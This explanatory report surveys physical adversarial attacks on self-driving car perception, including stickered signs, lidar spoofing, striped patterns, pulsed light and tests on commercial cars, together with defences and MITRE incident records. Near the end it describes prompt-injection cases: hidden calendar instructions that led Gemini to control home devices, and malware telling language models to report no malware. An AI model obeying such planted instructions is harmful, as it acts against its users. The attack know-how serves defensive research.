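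The percentages are less precise than they look. Fifteen successes in 15 photographs are compatible with a true rate as low as 82%, even if the photographs are treated as independent. Eykholt and colleagues also cropped every image by hand so that the sign always filled it the same way. When they cropped less carefully, the rate at which the abstract-art stickers produced the intended label fell to 70% on one classifier and 60% on the other, although 90% and 100% of the labels, respectively, were still wrong. No system in the car used the classifiers' labels.

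Cropping matters because a car has to find the sign before it can classify it. A reply from the same year states its finding in its title, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their attack also worked on a detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes the reply as part of a longer dispute. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had first shown a physical attack in 2016, Jiajun Lu and colleagues then argued that realistic changes of view would defeat such attacks, and two other teams answered with more robust ones.

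### Lidar and combined sensors

A lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of its laser pulses. If a reflection arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the object is 15 metres away. In a spoofing attack, an attacker uses a laser to send light that the sensor registers as a reflection. According to *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), early experiments made false points appear in the lidar's three-dimensional picture, and later ones controlled where the points appeared, even close to the vehicle.

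Much of this work used a single, older lidar model. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine lidars and three main types of object detector. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, which largely prevented attackers from creating false objects, according to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds*. Attacks that hid real objects worked on both old and new lidars, and these are more dangerous because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian does not brake.

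Most of these tests took place in controlled settings. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built equipment that could follow a moving vehicle. They tried the hiding attack at night on a private road, using a research vehicle that ran Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle travelled at 5 km/h to avoid damage to the facilities, so this trial is weak evidence about a car at road speed.

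Attackers can also disturb a lidar without a laser. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference on five commercial lidars and could add or remove points and switch some of the lidars off. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used ordinary flat mirrors to redirect a lidar's beams, which created false obstacles or hid real ones. The false readings disrupted Autoware's object detection and its map of free space.

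Most highly automated vehicles combine several sensors (sensor fusion) on the assumption that an attacker can't fool all of them at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) challenged this assumption with 3D-printed objects, such as a traffic cone that looked slightly worn. Changing an object's shape affects both its camera image and its laser reflections, whereas a sticker barely affects the lidar. The attacker had complete knowledge of the fusion software.

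In 100 recorded road scenes per object, the altered objects evaded the combined system more than 91% of the time. Objects made for one fusion method also evaded another in about 75% of attempts. A vehicle-mounted lidar then missed a printed object in 107 of 108 frames. The physical test of camera and lidar together used a miniature setup, where the object evaded both at 85% to 90% of 20 positions. The full-size physical evidence therefore covers only the lidar.

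### Repeated stripes and stereo depth

A stereo system estimates distance from two cameras mounted side by side. It finds the same point in both images and measures the shift between them, known as the disparity. The distance is

Z = fB / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and d the disparity. With f = 1,000, B = 0.3 metres and d = 20 pixels, the object is 15 metres away.

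On a striped surface, many points look the same. If the software matches a stripe with its neighbour and gets a disparity of 25 pixels instead of 20, it places the object at 12 metres instead of 15. A disparity that is too small makes the object seem farther away.

University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests of this weakness by Sara Rampazzi's team and two Japanese universities. They found it in several sensors, in conventional matching software and in AI models. In one driving test, they projected a repeated pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The following vehicle's perception system misjudged part of the surface as close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

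The announcement gives no success rates, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how often. Rampazzi points out that fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attacker, so a defence is worthwhile even for a manufacturer that considers deliberate attacks unlikely.

*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) tested a patterned covering on an object, using simulated and real stereo cameras. In a full driving system, the resulting depth errors caused missed obstacles and faulty path planning.

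### Pulsed light and high-dynamic-range cameras

Many cameras use high-dynamic-range (HDR) imaging, which merges several exposures taken in quick succession so that both bright and dark areas stay visible. It works only if the light stays steady during the sequence. Domeke and colleagues pointed a pulsed light at eight camera systems so that the lighting changed between exposures. The attacker needed a clear line of sight to the camera, but no access to it and no knowledge of its software or of any model that processed its images.

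They compared the pulses with steady light of the same measured brightness, to separate the effect of timing from ordinary dazzle. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light, and on a Wyze security camera about a third were. Compared with randomly timed flashes, 25% of frames on the iPhone and 34% on the Wyze were that much darker. Three of the other cameras produced no such frames, and their images mostly became brighter or lost local contrast.

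A camera without HDR was also affected. Between 27% and 30% of its frames were at least 50% darker than the controls, but few were at least 80% darker. HDR's merging of exposures therefore explains the darkest frames better than the disturbance as a whole.

The test that most resembled use in a car ran OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a parked vehicle. OpenPilot's screen normally showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when an object was in the way, but it showed neither under the pulsed light. The part of the image containing a traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23% of frames, while a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian appeared brighter, with glare.

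Domeke and colleagues did not observe OpenPilot's internal decisions, and they state that the test does not show that detection, planning or control failed. A missing path on the screen could mean that the software would have handed control back to the driver. The researchers also placed the light directly in front of the car to favour the attack. In simulation, the effect weakened with distance and was slight in daylight even at the closest range.

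### Attacks on the model and attacks on the sensor

These experiments exploit different weaknesses, and the distinction determines which repairs can help.

| What the attacker uses | What goes wrong | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers or a poster on a sign | The model mislabels a sign that the camera recorded accurately | Perturbation of the model's input |
| A reshaped 3D-printed object | Models for camera and lidar data both miss it | Perturbation of the model's input |
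| Repeated stripes | Software or a model matches the wrong points in two accurate images | Perturbation of the input, but not specific to one model |
| Mirrors | The lidar measures a redirected beam | Disturbance of the measurement |
| Lasers or electromagnetic interference | The lidar records false reflections or loses real ones | Disturbance of the sensor |
| Pulsed light | The camera merges exposures that disagree | Disturbance of the sensor's image processing |

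Adversarial training could help with the first two rows, because the image or lidar data still contain the information the model needs. But it cannot restore a cone that the camera has turned black. The distinction between disturbing the sensor and perturbing the model's input is not sharp, since an attacker who chooses false lidar points to suit a particular detector does both.

### Whether the car does anything wrong

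By 2023, researchers had published many ways to hide stop signs from detectors, and they usually measured success per video frame. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, asked whether a car would actually run the sign. (This is a different team from the one behind the 2023 survey.)

Researchers printed full-size altered signs, filmed them from the roadside at distances from 45 to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors found the signs. They then simulated a car with the same detection rates. The car also had a planner, a controller, and a tracker, which keeps a record of objects from one frame to the next. It made ten runs at each of three speeds.

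None of the published attacks made the car run a stop sign at speeds where it stopped for an unaltered one. The most successful attack had an average per-frame success rate of 71.2% across nine distance ranges, but this overstates its effect because the detector never found the sign, altered or unaltered, in the five farthest ranges. By the same measure, the detector missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time.

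Tracking accounts for most of the remaining gap. At 30 mph (48 km/h), the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, the detector still found one of the attacked signs in 90.4% of frames. If a tracker drops an object only after six consecutive misses, and the misses are independent, the chance that any given six frames are all misses is less than one in a million. The car had therefore registered the sign before it had to brake.

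Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's tracking and braking. Here a violation means the car crossed the stop line. YOLO is a family of fast detectors.

| Detector | Speed | Violations with published attack | Violations with redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
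| YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The 10% result needed a further adjustment to the attack. Faster cars did worse because they have to start braking farther from the sign, where it looks small and is easier to hide.

The zero violation rates also depended on strong braking. In further runs at 35 mph with other tracking and braking settings, the published attack caused violations in 18% of runs on average, and all the violations occurred with gentler braking. At that speed, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop, while one braking at 3.4 m/s² needs about 36. The second car has to recognise the sign at a distance where the attack hid it in nearly every frame.

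Attacks on pedestrian detection affected driving more than attacks on stop-sign detection. Wang and colleagues placed a published adversarial T-shirt pattern into real video, and it led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs. A redesigned version raised this to 82%. The finding that earlier attacks had no effect on driving therefore applies only to one kind of object under one set of conditions.

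With only ten runs per speed, zero violations is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 26%. The simulation also dropped detections at random within each distance range. On a real road, successive frames look alike, so misses tend to cluster, and streaks of misses long enough to make the tracker discard a sign could be more common than in the simulation.

Cao and colleagues reported a stronger effect in 2021. In 100 simulated runs, a car using the open-source Apollo driving system always hit their altered cone and never hit a normal one. This is probably because their object escaped detection in nearly every frame, leaving the tracker few earlier detections to use.

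*SoK* (2025), a later review with the same short title as Khan and colleagues', lists the conditions under which a sensor attack can lead to a driving error. For example, hiding an object from lidar leads to a collision only if lidar dominates the sensor fusion and the attacker can sustain the effect with little interruption. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that a false obstacle meant to stop a car fails if the planner routes the car round it.

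### Cross-checking sensors

If two sensors measure the same scene, a disagreement between them may reveal an attack. How much this helps depends on how the system combines their readings. If a car brakes when either sensor detects an object, an attacker must hide the object from both to prevent braking. As with an ensemble of models, this protection disappears if the same attack works on both. The rule also lets an attacker stop the car by making just one sensor detect a false obstacle. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect an object, false obstacles are harder to create but real ones are easier to hide.

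The experiment by Cao and colleagues is direct evidence that one object can fool both a camera and a lidar. Fusion is still useful, because their attacker had to know the software and produce a special object, and a sticker or a pulsed light would leave the lidar largely unaffected. However, a lidar can't fully replace a camera. Domeke and colleagues note that it may not recover the content of a sign or the colour of a traffic light. Extra sensors also cost money, and Lopez Pellicer and colleagues cite Tesla as a manufacturer that deliberately omits lidar and radar.

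Khan and colleagues found that 16 of the 48 studies proposed defences based on fusion, often without testing whether the fusion could handle the attack being studied. How much these defences help is therefore mostly unmeasured.

Checking lidar against motion sensors has more support. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) compared the position a vehicle calculated from lidar with the one implied by its inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. They report that this accurately detected spoofing and reduced the resulting position error. Many vehicles already carry inertial sensors, so the added hardware cost is low. The method protects the vehicle's estimate of its position, but it would not reveal a hidden pedestrian.

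Cars can also compare sensor data with one another. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) assumes that a laser can compromise only one lidar at a time, so another vehicle's lidar can expose the deception. The paper acknowledges that a specially shaped object may fool several lidars. Sharing data also requires a second vehicle nearby and a way to trust its data.

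### Consistency over time and space

The tracker in Wang and colleagues' simulation defeated every published stop-sign attack in the main test, although it was not designed as a security measure. Some cars on sale also keep a sign in memory after it leaves the camera's view. A tracker needs little computation, but it delays the confirmation of objects. If it requires four detections in a row at 20 frames a second, it confirms an object 0.15 seconds after the first detection, by which time a car at 35 mph has travelled more than 2 metres. A longer memory protects real signs better but also retains false objects for longer.

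An attack redesigned to account for tracking caused violations in about 98% of runs across three published tracking settings and two levels of braking.

A consistency check can also work inside the camera. Domeke and colleagues tested software that compares the brightness of each exposure with its usual value and discards any that doesn't fit before merging begins. It found the corrupted exposure in all 756 simulated night scenes and discarded no clean exposures. The typical brightness error fell from 60% to 13%.

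The unoptimised prototype added 109 milliseconds per image, more than three times the interval between frames at 30 frames a second. The test always corrupted the longest of three exposures, so it was easier to handle than a real attack that might affect several. Headlights and flickering lamps can also make exposures inconsistent, and discarding one then loses detail for no benefit. Only a camera manufacturer could add such a check to most products.

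For stereo cameras, the Florida team changed conventional matching software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong depth, and modified AI models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested both changes in simulation and on a real vehicle, but the announcement includes no figures for the improvement, the computing time or the effect on ordinary scenes. A striped object still has few distinctive points to match, so a system that rejects a doubtful depth needs another source of distance data.

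*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) reports that jamming turns a lidar's three-dimensional picture into almost pure noise, so existing countermeasures do not prevent serious failures such as missed pedestrians. The study instead tries to reconstruct the scene from the full light signal the sensor receives, before the sensor reduces it to points.

### Detecting patches

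A patch detector searches an image for an area that looks artificial, such as a small region with unusually dense texture, and covers it before classification. Because it covers only what it finds, it takes less computation than the certified methods described earlier, but it provides no guarantee. In 2020 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues showed that attackers could easily break several defences that remove patches from images if they knew about those defences.

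Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers resemble graffiti because people expect to see graffiti on signs. A detector sensitive enough to catch such stickers may also mask harmless stickers and graffiti, hiding part of a sign that the classifier would have read correctly. The detector also doesn't protect against a reshaped object.

Another approach is to make the classifier less sensitive to patches. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) trains small sign classifiers using models that handle both images and text. The researchers attached patches based on Eykholt and colleagues' method to a real speed-limit sign and photographed it at four distances. Four ordinary networks labelled the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the versions trained this way did so in 12.

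That large gain rests on very little evidence, since the 16 cases come from four distances and one sign. The farthest photograph was taken from less than 5 metres away, but Wang and colleagues' simulated car needed 15 metres to stop at 30 mph. The patches were also made for other models, and the researchers leave testing against attackers with direct access to the defended network to future work.

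### Falling back to a simpler controller

A car can also limit the damage after its perception has failed. In the usual design, a monitor watches the main driving software and hands control to a much simpler program when something looks wrong. The simple program might only slow the car and stop it in its lane. Because it does so little, engineers can check it far more thoroughly than a neural network.

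Automatic emergency braking based on radar or ultrasound works similarly and would not depend on the camera and lidar that Cao and colleagues attacked. They cite a study in which the systems in popular cars failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time. Avoiding the other 40% of crashes is still a substantial benefit, but these were ordinary crash tests, and the benefit under a deliberate attack on perception remains unmeasured.

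The monitor has to detect the attack early enough for the car to stop. At 30 mph, a car needs about 15 metres to stop if it brakes hard and about 26 metres if it brakes gently, so if the alarm comes at 20 metres, the car has to brake hard. If an attack hides a pedestrian without making the sensor data look unusual, the monitor may not raise an alarm.

Rampazzi warns that stopping can also be dangerous, because unexpected hard braking creates a hazard for the vehicles behind. An attacker who wants to stop traffic could deliberately trigger this fallback, which may take less effort than fooling the main system. Slowing gradually reduces the risk to following vehicles but leaves less protection against a real obstacle, so the right response depends on the speed, the traffic and the monitor's confidence.

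## Tests on commercial vehicles

Commercial cars are closed products, so researchers testing one must first find out how its classifiers respond. Some have broken into the car's computer, and others have prepared attacks on public surrogate models or used trial and error while watching the dashboard. Few such tests exist, and most cover only one or two cars.

### Tesla's wipers and lane recognition

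*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Tencent Keen Security Lab, involved the most privileged access. The lab belongs to the Chinese technology company Tencent, a Tesla investor according to Electrek's *Hackers show how Tesla Autopilot can be tricked*. The lab's researchers had found a way to take full control of the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. On a Model S with 2018 software, they could read the program files, send their own images to a neural network and record its output.

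Even so, the researchers treated the network as a black box, partly because some of its layers were proprietary and compiled. They had to query it, and each query took at least a second. This was still far faster than showing signs to a car, and the computer returned a score instead of a dashboard label.

The researchers first targeted the automatic wipers. Most cars detect rain with an optical sensor, but this Tesla used a camera and a network that estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely the windscreen is to be wet. A perturbed image file raised the estimate from 0.01 to 0.82, although people could hardly see the difference. The change affected the whole picture, so the researchers could not reproduce it outside the computer. Instead, they put a screen in front of the car and used the car's responses to find an image that started the wipers on a dry windscreen.

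Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's reply with its results. Tesla said that a television directly in front of the windscreen was neither a real-world situation nor a safety issue. It added that the automatic wiper setting was still in beta and that drivers could choose the manual one. Tesla is right that the harm is small. The test matters more as evidence that a neural network in a commercial car can misclassify a physical scene set up by an attacker.

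The lane tests had more serious results. Tencent Keen Security Lab could hide a lane line only with markings so conspicuous that it expected a driver to notice them, and it concluded that lane recognition was robust in ordinary conditions. Creating a false lane was easier. A few small stickers on the road at an intersection led the car, while it was steering itself, into the lane for oncoming traffic. Few studies have shown such a system-level effect on a commercial car. The lab tested one scene and does not report the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown.

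Tesla answered that this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so. The researchers argued that the car should recognise a lane that leads into oncoming traffic and ignore it. The two positions are compatible, since a driver can be responsible for catching an error that the car should not make. But Tesla's answer depends on the driver noticing a wrong turn in the middle of an intersection, and nobody measured how quickly drivers do.

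InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* reports that Tesla also praised the researchers' effort and skill but told them that the report did not qualify for its bug bounty, a reward for finding security flaws. Tesla had already fixed the flaw that gave them control of the computer. The fix makes reconnaissance harder but does not affect the stickers, which work without access to the target car.

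### A speed sign and a strip of tape

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes an attack carried out without such access. ("ADAS" stands for advanced driver-assistance systems.) McAfee's researchers built a surrogate, a sign classifier connected to a webcam, and made stickers that caused it to misread signs. They then tested stickered signs on two 2016 Teslas with Mobileye camera systems. The attack transferred almost immediately, and the cars read a 35 mph (56 km/h) sign as 85 mph (137 km/h).

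From then on the researchers used the dashboard display for reconnaissance, checking it each time they removed stickers, until a single short strip of black tape was enough to fool the camera. The commercial camera was therefore easier to fool than the surrogate, which had needed several stickers in particular places. Someone with no knowledge of machine learning might have found the same weakness using a car and some tape.

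Owners' forums and Tesla's release notes suggested that the cruise control could adopt the speed limit the car had read. When a colleague's Tesla with the necessary features passed the altered sign, it began to accelerate towards 85 mph. The driver braked well before it reached that speed. The effect required a particular sequence of driver actions, and McAfee called the work "highly academic at this time".

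McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye of its findings about three months or more before publishing them. Both companies welcomed the research, but neither planned to change the existing system. Mobileye said its newer cameras handled such cases, and a 2020 vehicle with the latest camera read the sign correctly in very limited tests. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016.

Mobileye also argued that the tape could fool a human driver, that the system was meant to assist a driver rather than drive, and that autonomous vehicles would check camera readings against maps and other data. *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reports this reply and adds that Tesla did not respond to requests for comment. The comparison with human drivers is only partly convincing, because a driver who misread the digit would probably still doubt an 85 mph limit on a 35 mph road, and cruise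 control software could apply the same check.

Mobileye had a similar dispute over a drone that projected a street sign. One of the company's driver-assistance units treated the projection as a real sign, and Mobileye insisted that this was not a vulnerability because the system had detected an image of a sign and recognised it. *Signs from above* objects that no human driver would have accepted that sign. It also concedes that the unit could do little harm because it was not meant to drive the car. The test shows that the unit lacked a check on context. It reveals little about the classifier's decision boundary, because the projection was not a perturbation computed against a model.

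### From one car to four

Academic teams also tested their attacks on single cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found two such tests, one from 2022 on an unnamed model and one from 2024 on a Tesla. Both teams reported success, but they tried each attack only once. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%.

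Wang and colleagues, including all five researchers behind the 2023 simulation of altered stop signs, therefore tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. They concentrated on hiding attacks, which are meant to keep a car from displaying a sign that is present. They selected three published attacks, from 2018 (by Eykholt and colleagues), 2019 and 2022, because these had transferred between machine-learning models in physical tests.

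The researchers used only public material for reconnaissance. They computed each attack on two surrogates, widely used object detectors, and never queried a car to improve the result. None of the three attacks had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them with advice from the original teams. On the original surrogates, two of the rebuilt attacks performed about as well as the originals, and the third performed better.

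The researchers printed altered versions of a STOP sign and a 25 mph (40 km/h) sign and set them up on the empty roof of a car park. Each car started about 50 metres away and drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h). Each pass counted as one attempt, which succeeded if the car did not display the STOP sign before passing it, or the speed limit on passing the sign. Every car displayed the unaltered signs in all three runs.

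Combining three attacks with two surrogate models gave six altered versions of each sign. Only one of the cars could read both kinds of sign, so there were five sign-recognition functions to test and 30 combinations of function and altered version.

| Car | Altered STOP signs that the car failed to display | Altered 25 mph signs that the car failed to display | Keeps signs in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
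| C1 | 0 of 6 | Cannot read them | No |
| C2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Cannot read them | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Cannot read them | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, altered STOP signs defeated C2 in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transferred attacks in the original papers. A published attack can therefore work every time against one function of one car but fail against the rest.

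Published transfer rates did not reliably predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, had fooled a commercial car in its original paper but failed on all four cars in these tests. One of the two attacks that worked had a reported rate of only 18.9%. The choice of surrogate also mattered, since each successful attack failed on C2 when the researchers prepared it on the other surrogate.

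The 6.67% success rate applies to an attacker who picks one combination blindly. An attacker who owns the same vehicle model as the intended victim could test all six altered signs and keep any that worked. By this measure, the attacks defeated one of the five functions.

The comparison with 51.6% is also inexact because the original papers mostly counted video frames or short stretches of road, whereas this study counted whole drives past a sign. When Wang and colleagues used the older measure to test their rebuilt attacks on six other public detectors, the average success rate was 39.1%, so part of the drop from 51.6% appeared before any commercial car was tested.

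### Signs that stay in memory

The researchers investigated why attacks that fooled detectors so seldom affected cars. They showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past where the sign had been. In every run, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there. The STOP symbol stayed on the display until the car had passed the spot, while for a speed limit sign the display changed as the car went by.

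These cars evidently store a sign's type and position, and clear the record only after passing the sign. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. An ordinary tracker, like the one in the driving simulation, typically drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it.

Because the car stores the signs it detects, an attack meant to hide a sign has to work whenever the car might otherwise detect it, while an attack meant to make a false sign appear has to work only once.

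Suppose a car has 20 such moments on its approach, and that they are independent. An attack that hides the sign with probability 0.9 at each moment succeeds overall with probability

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

An attack that makes a false sign appear with probability only 0.1 at each moment succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − 0.1)²⁰ = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

The attack that appears nine times as effective against the model is about one seventh as effective against the car.

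A designer could make the car wait for a second detection before storing a sign. Under the same assumptions, this lowers the false sign's chance of success from 88% to 61% but raises the hiding attack's chance from 12% to 39%. Changing the number of required detections reduces one risk only by increasing the other, so reducing both takes a better classifier or a separate source of information, such as a map.

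### Why real moments are not independent

Successive images share the same sticker and light, so an attack that works at one moment is likely to work at the next. If each attack worked either at every moment or at none, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the false-sign attack 10%. If the moments were only partly linked, the success rates would fall between these figures and those for independent moments.

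In the car tests, the outcome seems to have depended much more on the particular combination of sign and car than on luck during the approach. If every drive had had the same independent 12.6% chance of success, roughly the rate the researchers calculated for transferred hiding attacks, about ten of the 30 combinations should have produced a mixture of successes and failures, but none did.

The distance at which an attack works also matters. An attack that always works on the far half of the approach and never on the near half has an average success rate of 50%. On a vehicle with sign memory, however, such an attack always fails if it is meant to hide a sign and always succeeds if it is meant to make a false one appear.

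Wang and colleagues designed two metrics that take distance into account. They divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If d is the distance at which the detector normally starts to find the sign, v the car's speed and t the time needed to store it, then m = d/(vt). Write hⱼ for the chance that a hiding attack works in stretch j, and aⱼ for the chance that a false sign appears there. The metrics are

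hiding = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

false sign = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₘ).

If the two attacks are equally effective in every stretch, the false sign's success rate is never lower than that of hiding, because hiding must work in every stretch and the false sign in only one. With five independent stretches and a 50% chance in each, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and the false sign succeeds 96.9% of the time.

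The table shows the metrics for printed STOP signs that the researchers measured outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres. "Before" is the plain average over distance, and "after" accounts for sign memory.

| Attack | Model it was designed for, before | After | Other models, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding, 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Hiding, 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
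| Hiding, 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |
| False sign, 2019 | 29.1% | 87.6% | 31.7% | 64.2% |

The 2019 paper proposed a hiding attack and a false-sign attack. The hiding attack did better than the false-sign attack by the older measure, but does worse when sign memory is taken into account.

These percentages are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Multiplying the chances treats the stretches as independent, so the metrics account for distance but not for the lighting or sticker that the stretches share. The metrics also depend on t, which nobody has measured. One second was enough to store a sign, but a shorter time might be enough. The researchers averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds. At 30 mph (48 km/h) and 30 metres, that range gives between 2 and 45 stretches. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time in each stretch would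 therefore succeed on anywhere from 79% of drives down to about 1%.

Oddly, two of the hiding attacks in the table score higher on other models than on the ones they were designed for. This is probably because one weak distance range can bring a product close to zero, and averaging over six models reduces that effect.

### How much memory explains

Wang and colleagues consider sign memory a possible major factor in the low success rate on commercial cars, and note that their metric predicts a similarly low rate. The results for individual cars support this explanation less strongly, because all six attacks failed on C1, which showed no sign memory, and the only car that any attack defeated, C2, does keep signs in memory. Memory makes hiding a sign harder in principle, but something else must have protected C1, perhaps a classifier that differs more from the public surrogates.

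The researchers also do not know why C2 was vulnerable. They suggest that the manufacturer may have set the detector to avoid false alarms, which would make real signs easier to hide, or that the detector may be an older design, because new ones take years to reach production. Testing these ideas would require the manufacturer's help or access to the car's computer.

The researchers drove slowly for safety, which probably made hiding a sign look harder than it would be on a road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to store a sign, and an attack has an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, the attack would succeed in about 10% of the slow drives and 66% of the fast ones. Some of the 28 failures might therefore not carry over to normal traffic.

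### Limits of the four-car test

Three drives are too few to estimate the success rate of any single combination precisely. Three failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, and three successes with one as low as 37%. The researchers reply that each drive contains many chances for detection, so a few more drives would be unlikely to change the result. Testing one car took more than two hours, and 30 drives per sign would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed. The evidence that most combinations fail is much stronger because it comes from 84 drives without a success.

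The test covered two types of sign, only on sunny afternoons, and measured what the car displayed. If the car fails to show a STOP sign, the driver can still see the sign itself, so the direct effect is that the driver loses a reminder.

The researchers name five car models and say they tested four, but do not reveal which four or which one is C2. They agreed to this with the manufacturers when they reported the results. This secrecy protects the companies, but owners of these models cannot find out whether the result applies to their cars, and another team could not repeat the C2 test without trying several cars.

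According to Wang and colleagues, the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes the sales of all five candidate brands. If the untested car was the Toyota, the best-selling of the five, the share falls to about 19%. The estimate also assumes that one model represents everything its brand sells, although cameras may differ between models and years.

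The test in the rooftop car park also differed from driving on a public road because no map contains a temporary sign there, so the test isolated the camera. On a public road, a map could supply a STOP sign hidden from the camera or contradict a false speed limit, as Mobileye argued in 2020. The researchers looked at 13 brands that offer sign recognition and found that, for 12 of them, the websites and manuals mention only a camera. Maps also tend to lack temporary limits at roadworks, where a camera is most useful.

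All these results describe the software the vehicles ran when they were tested. A manufacturer can replace a sign classifier in an update, which might remove the weakness in C2 or introduce one in C3. The tests would have to be repeated on the same vehicle models to detect such changes.

### False signs on two more cars

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) later tested the kind of attack that sign memory should help, in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* ("T2I" means text-to-image). They used an AI image generator to make pictures that a car would take for a traffic sign but that people would take for something like an advertisement or graffiti. They developed the attack on public models and then tried it on commercial cars from two leading brands, without access to the cars' software.

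Each car drove past a picture ten times in every scenario, with the picture either directly ahead or off to the side. Between drives, the team moved the car away from the site and made sure its memory was clear, so that a sign remembered from one drive would not be counted again in the next. An observer in the back seat watched the displays, which showed the false sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a warning of children crossing, in 97% of drives.

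Commercial cars in the 2024 study resisted most attempts to hide a sign, but these two cars displayed signs that were not there nearly every time. This difference does not prove that memory is the reason, because the two studies used different attacks, and Ma and colleagues did not try to hide signs from the same cars. They say they do not understand why their pictures transfer so well. Two of the researchers also worked on the 2024 study, so an independent group has yet to confirm either result.

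The 97% figure comes from two cars, two types of sign and one sunny afternoon, so it cannot be generalized to all cars. The observer also recorded only what appeared on the displays. A false 5 km/h limit is a nuisance if the car only displays it, but it could cause sudden braking on a fast road if the cruise control adopts it. The cruise control in the 2016 Tesla did adopt the 85 mph reading.

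## Incident records, practitioner surveys and official rules

Researchers have made commercial cars misread signs, but that does not show that anyone has done so to cause harm. Evidence on real attacks comes from incident records and surveys of people who build AI systems.

### Case studies in MITRE's catalogue

The July 2026 release of MITRE's ATLAS catalogue contains 68 case studies as well as techniques. MITRE classes 50 of the case studies as exercises, carried out by researchers or security testers, and 18 as incidents. Researchers also carried out one of the incidents, gaining access to the private code of the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, while other people carried out the remaining 17.

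None of the 68 concerns a vehicle, an industrial plant, a power grid or a medical device. The closest is a 2025 exercise in which SafeBreach researchers hid instructions in a calendar invitation. Google's Gemini assistant followed them and could operate windows, boilers and lights in a connected home. The researchers achieved a real physical effect, but they did so by instructing a language model and did not have to evade a classifier.

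MITRE links each case to the techniques involved, and 12 of the first 21 cases list "Evade AI Model". Judging by their descriptions, at least four later cases also involve evasion or an attempt at it. Real attackers or criminal toolmakers were behind five of these 16.

| Incident | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese tax office, from 2018 | Turned photographs of faces into moving video and fed it to a facial-recognition check | $77 million in fraud |
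| California unemployment claims, 2020–2021 | One man wore wigs in forged licences and matching selfies | Dozens of at least 180 claims approved, worth at least $3.4 million |
| Commercial phishing detector, 2022 | Altered company logos on fake websites by hand | Fooled one image classifier, but other parts of the system flagged the sites |
| Identity checks at financial firms, 2024 | Sold a tool that makes fake documents and selfie videos | No count of successful uses |
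| Malware prototype, 2025 | Included a written instruction telling language models to report no malware | Failed on the models tested |

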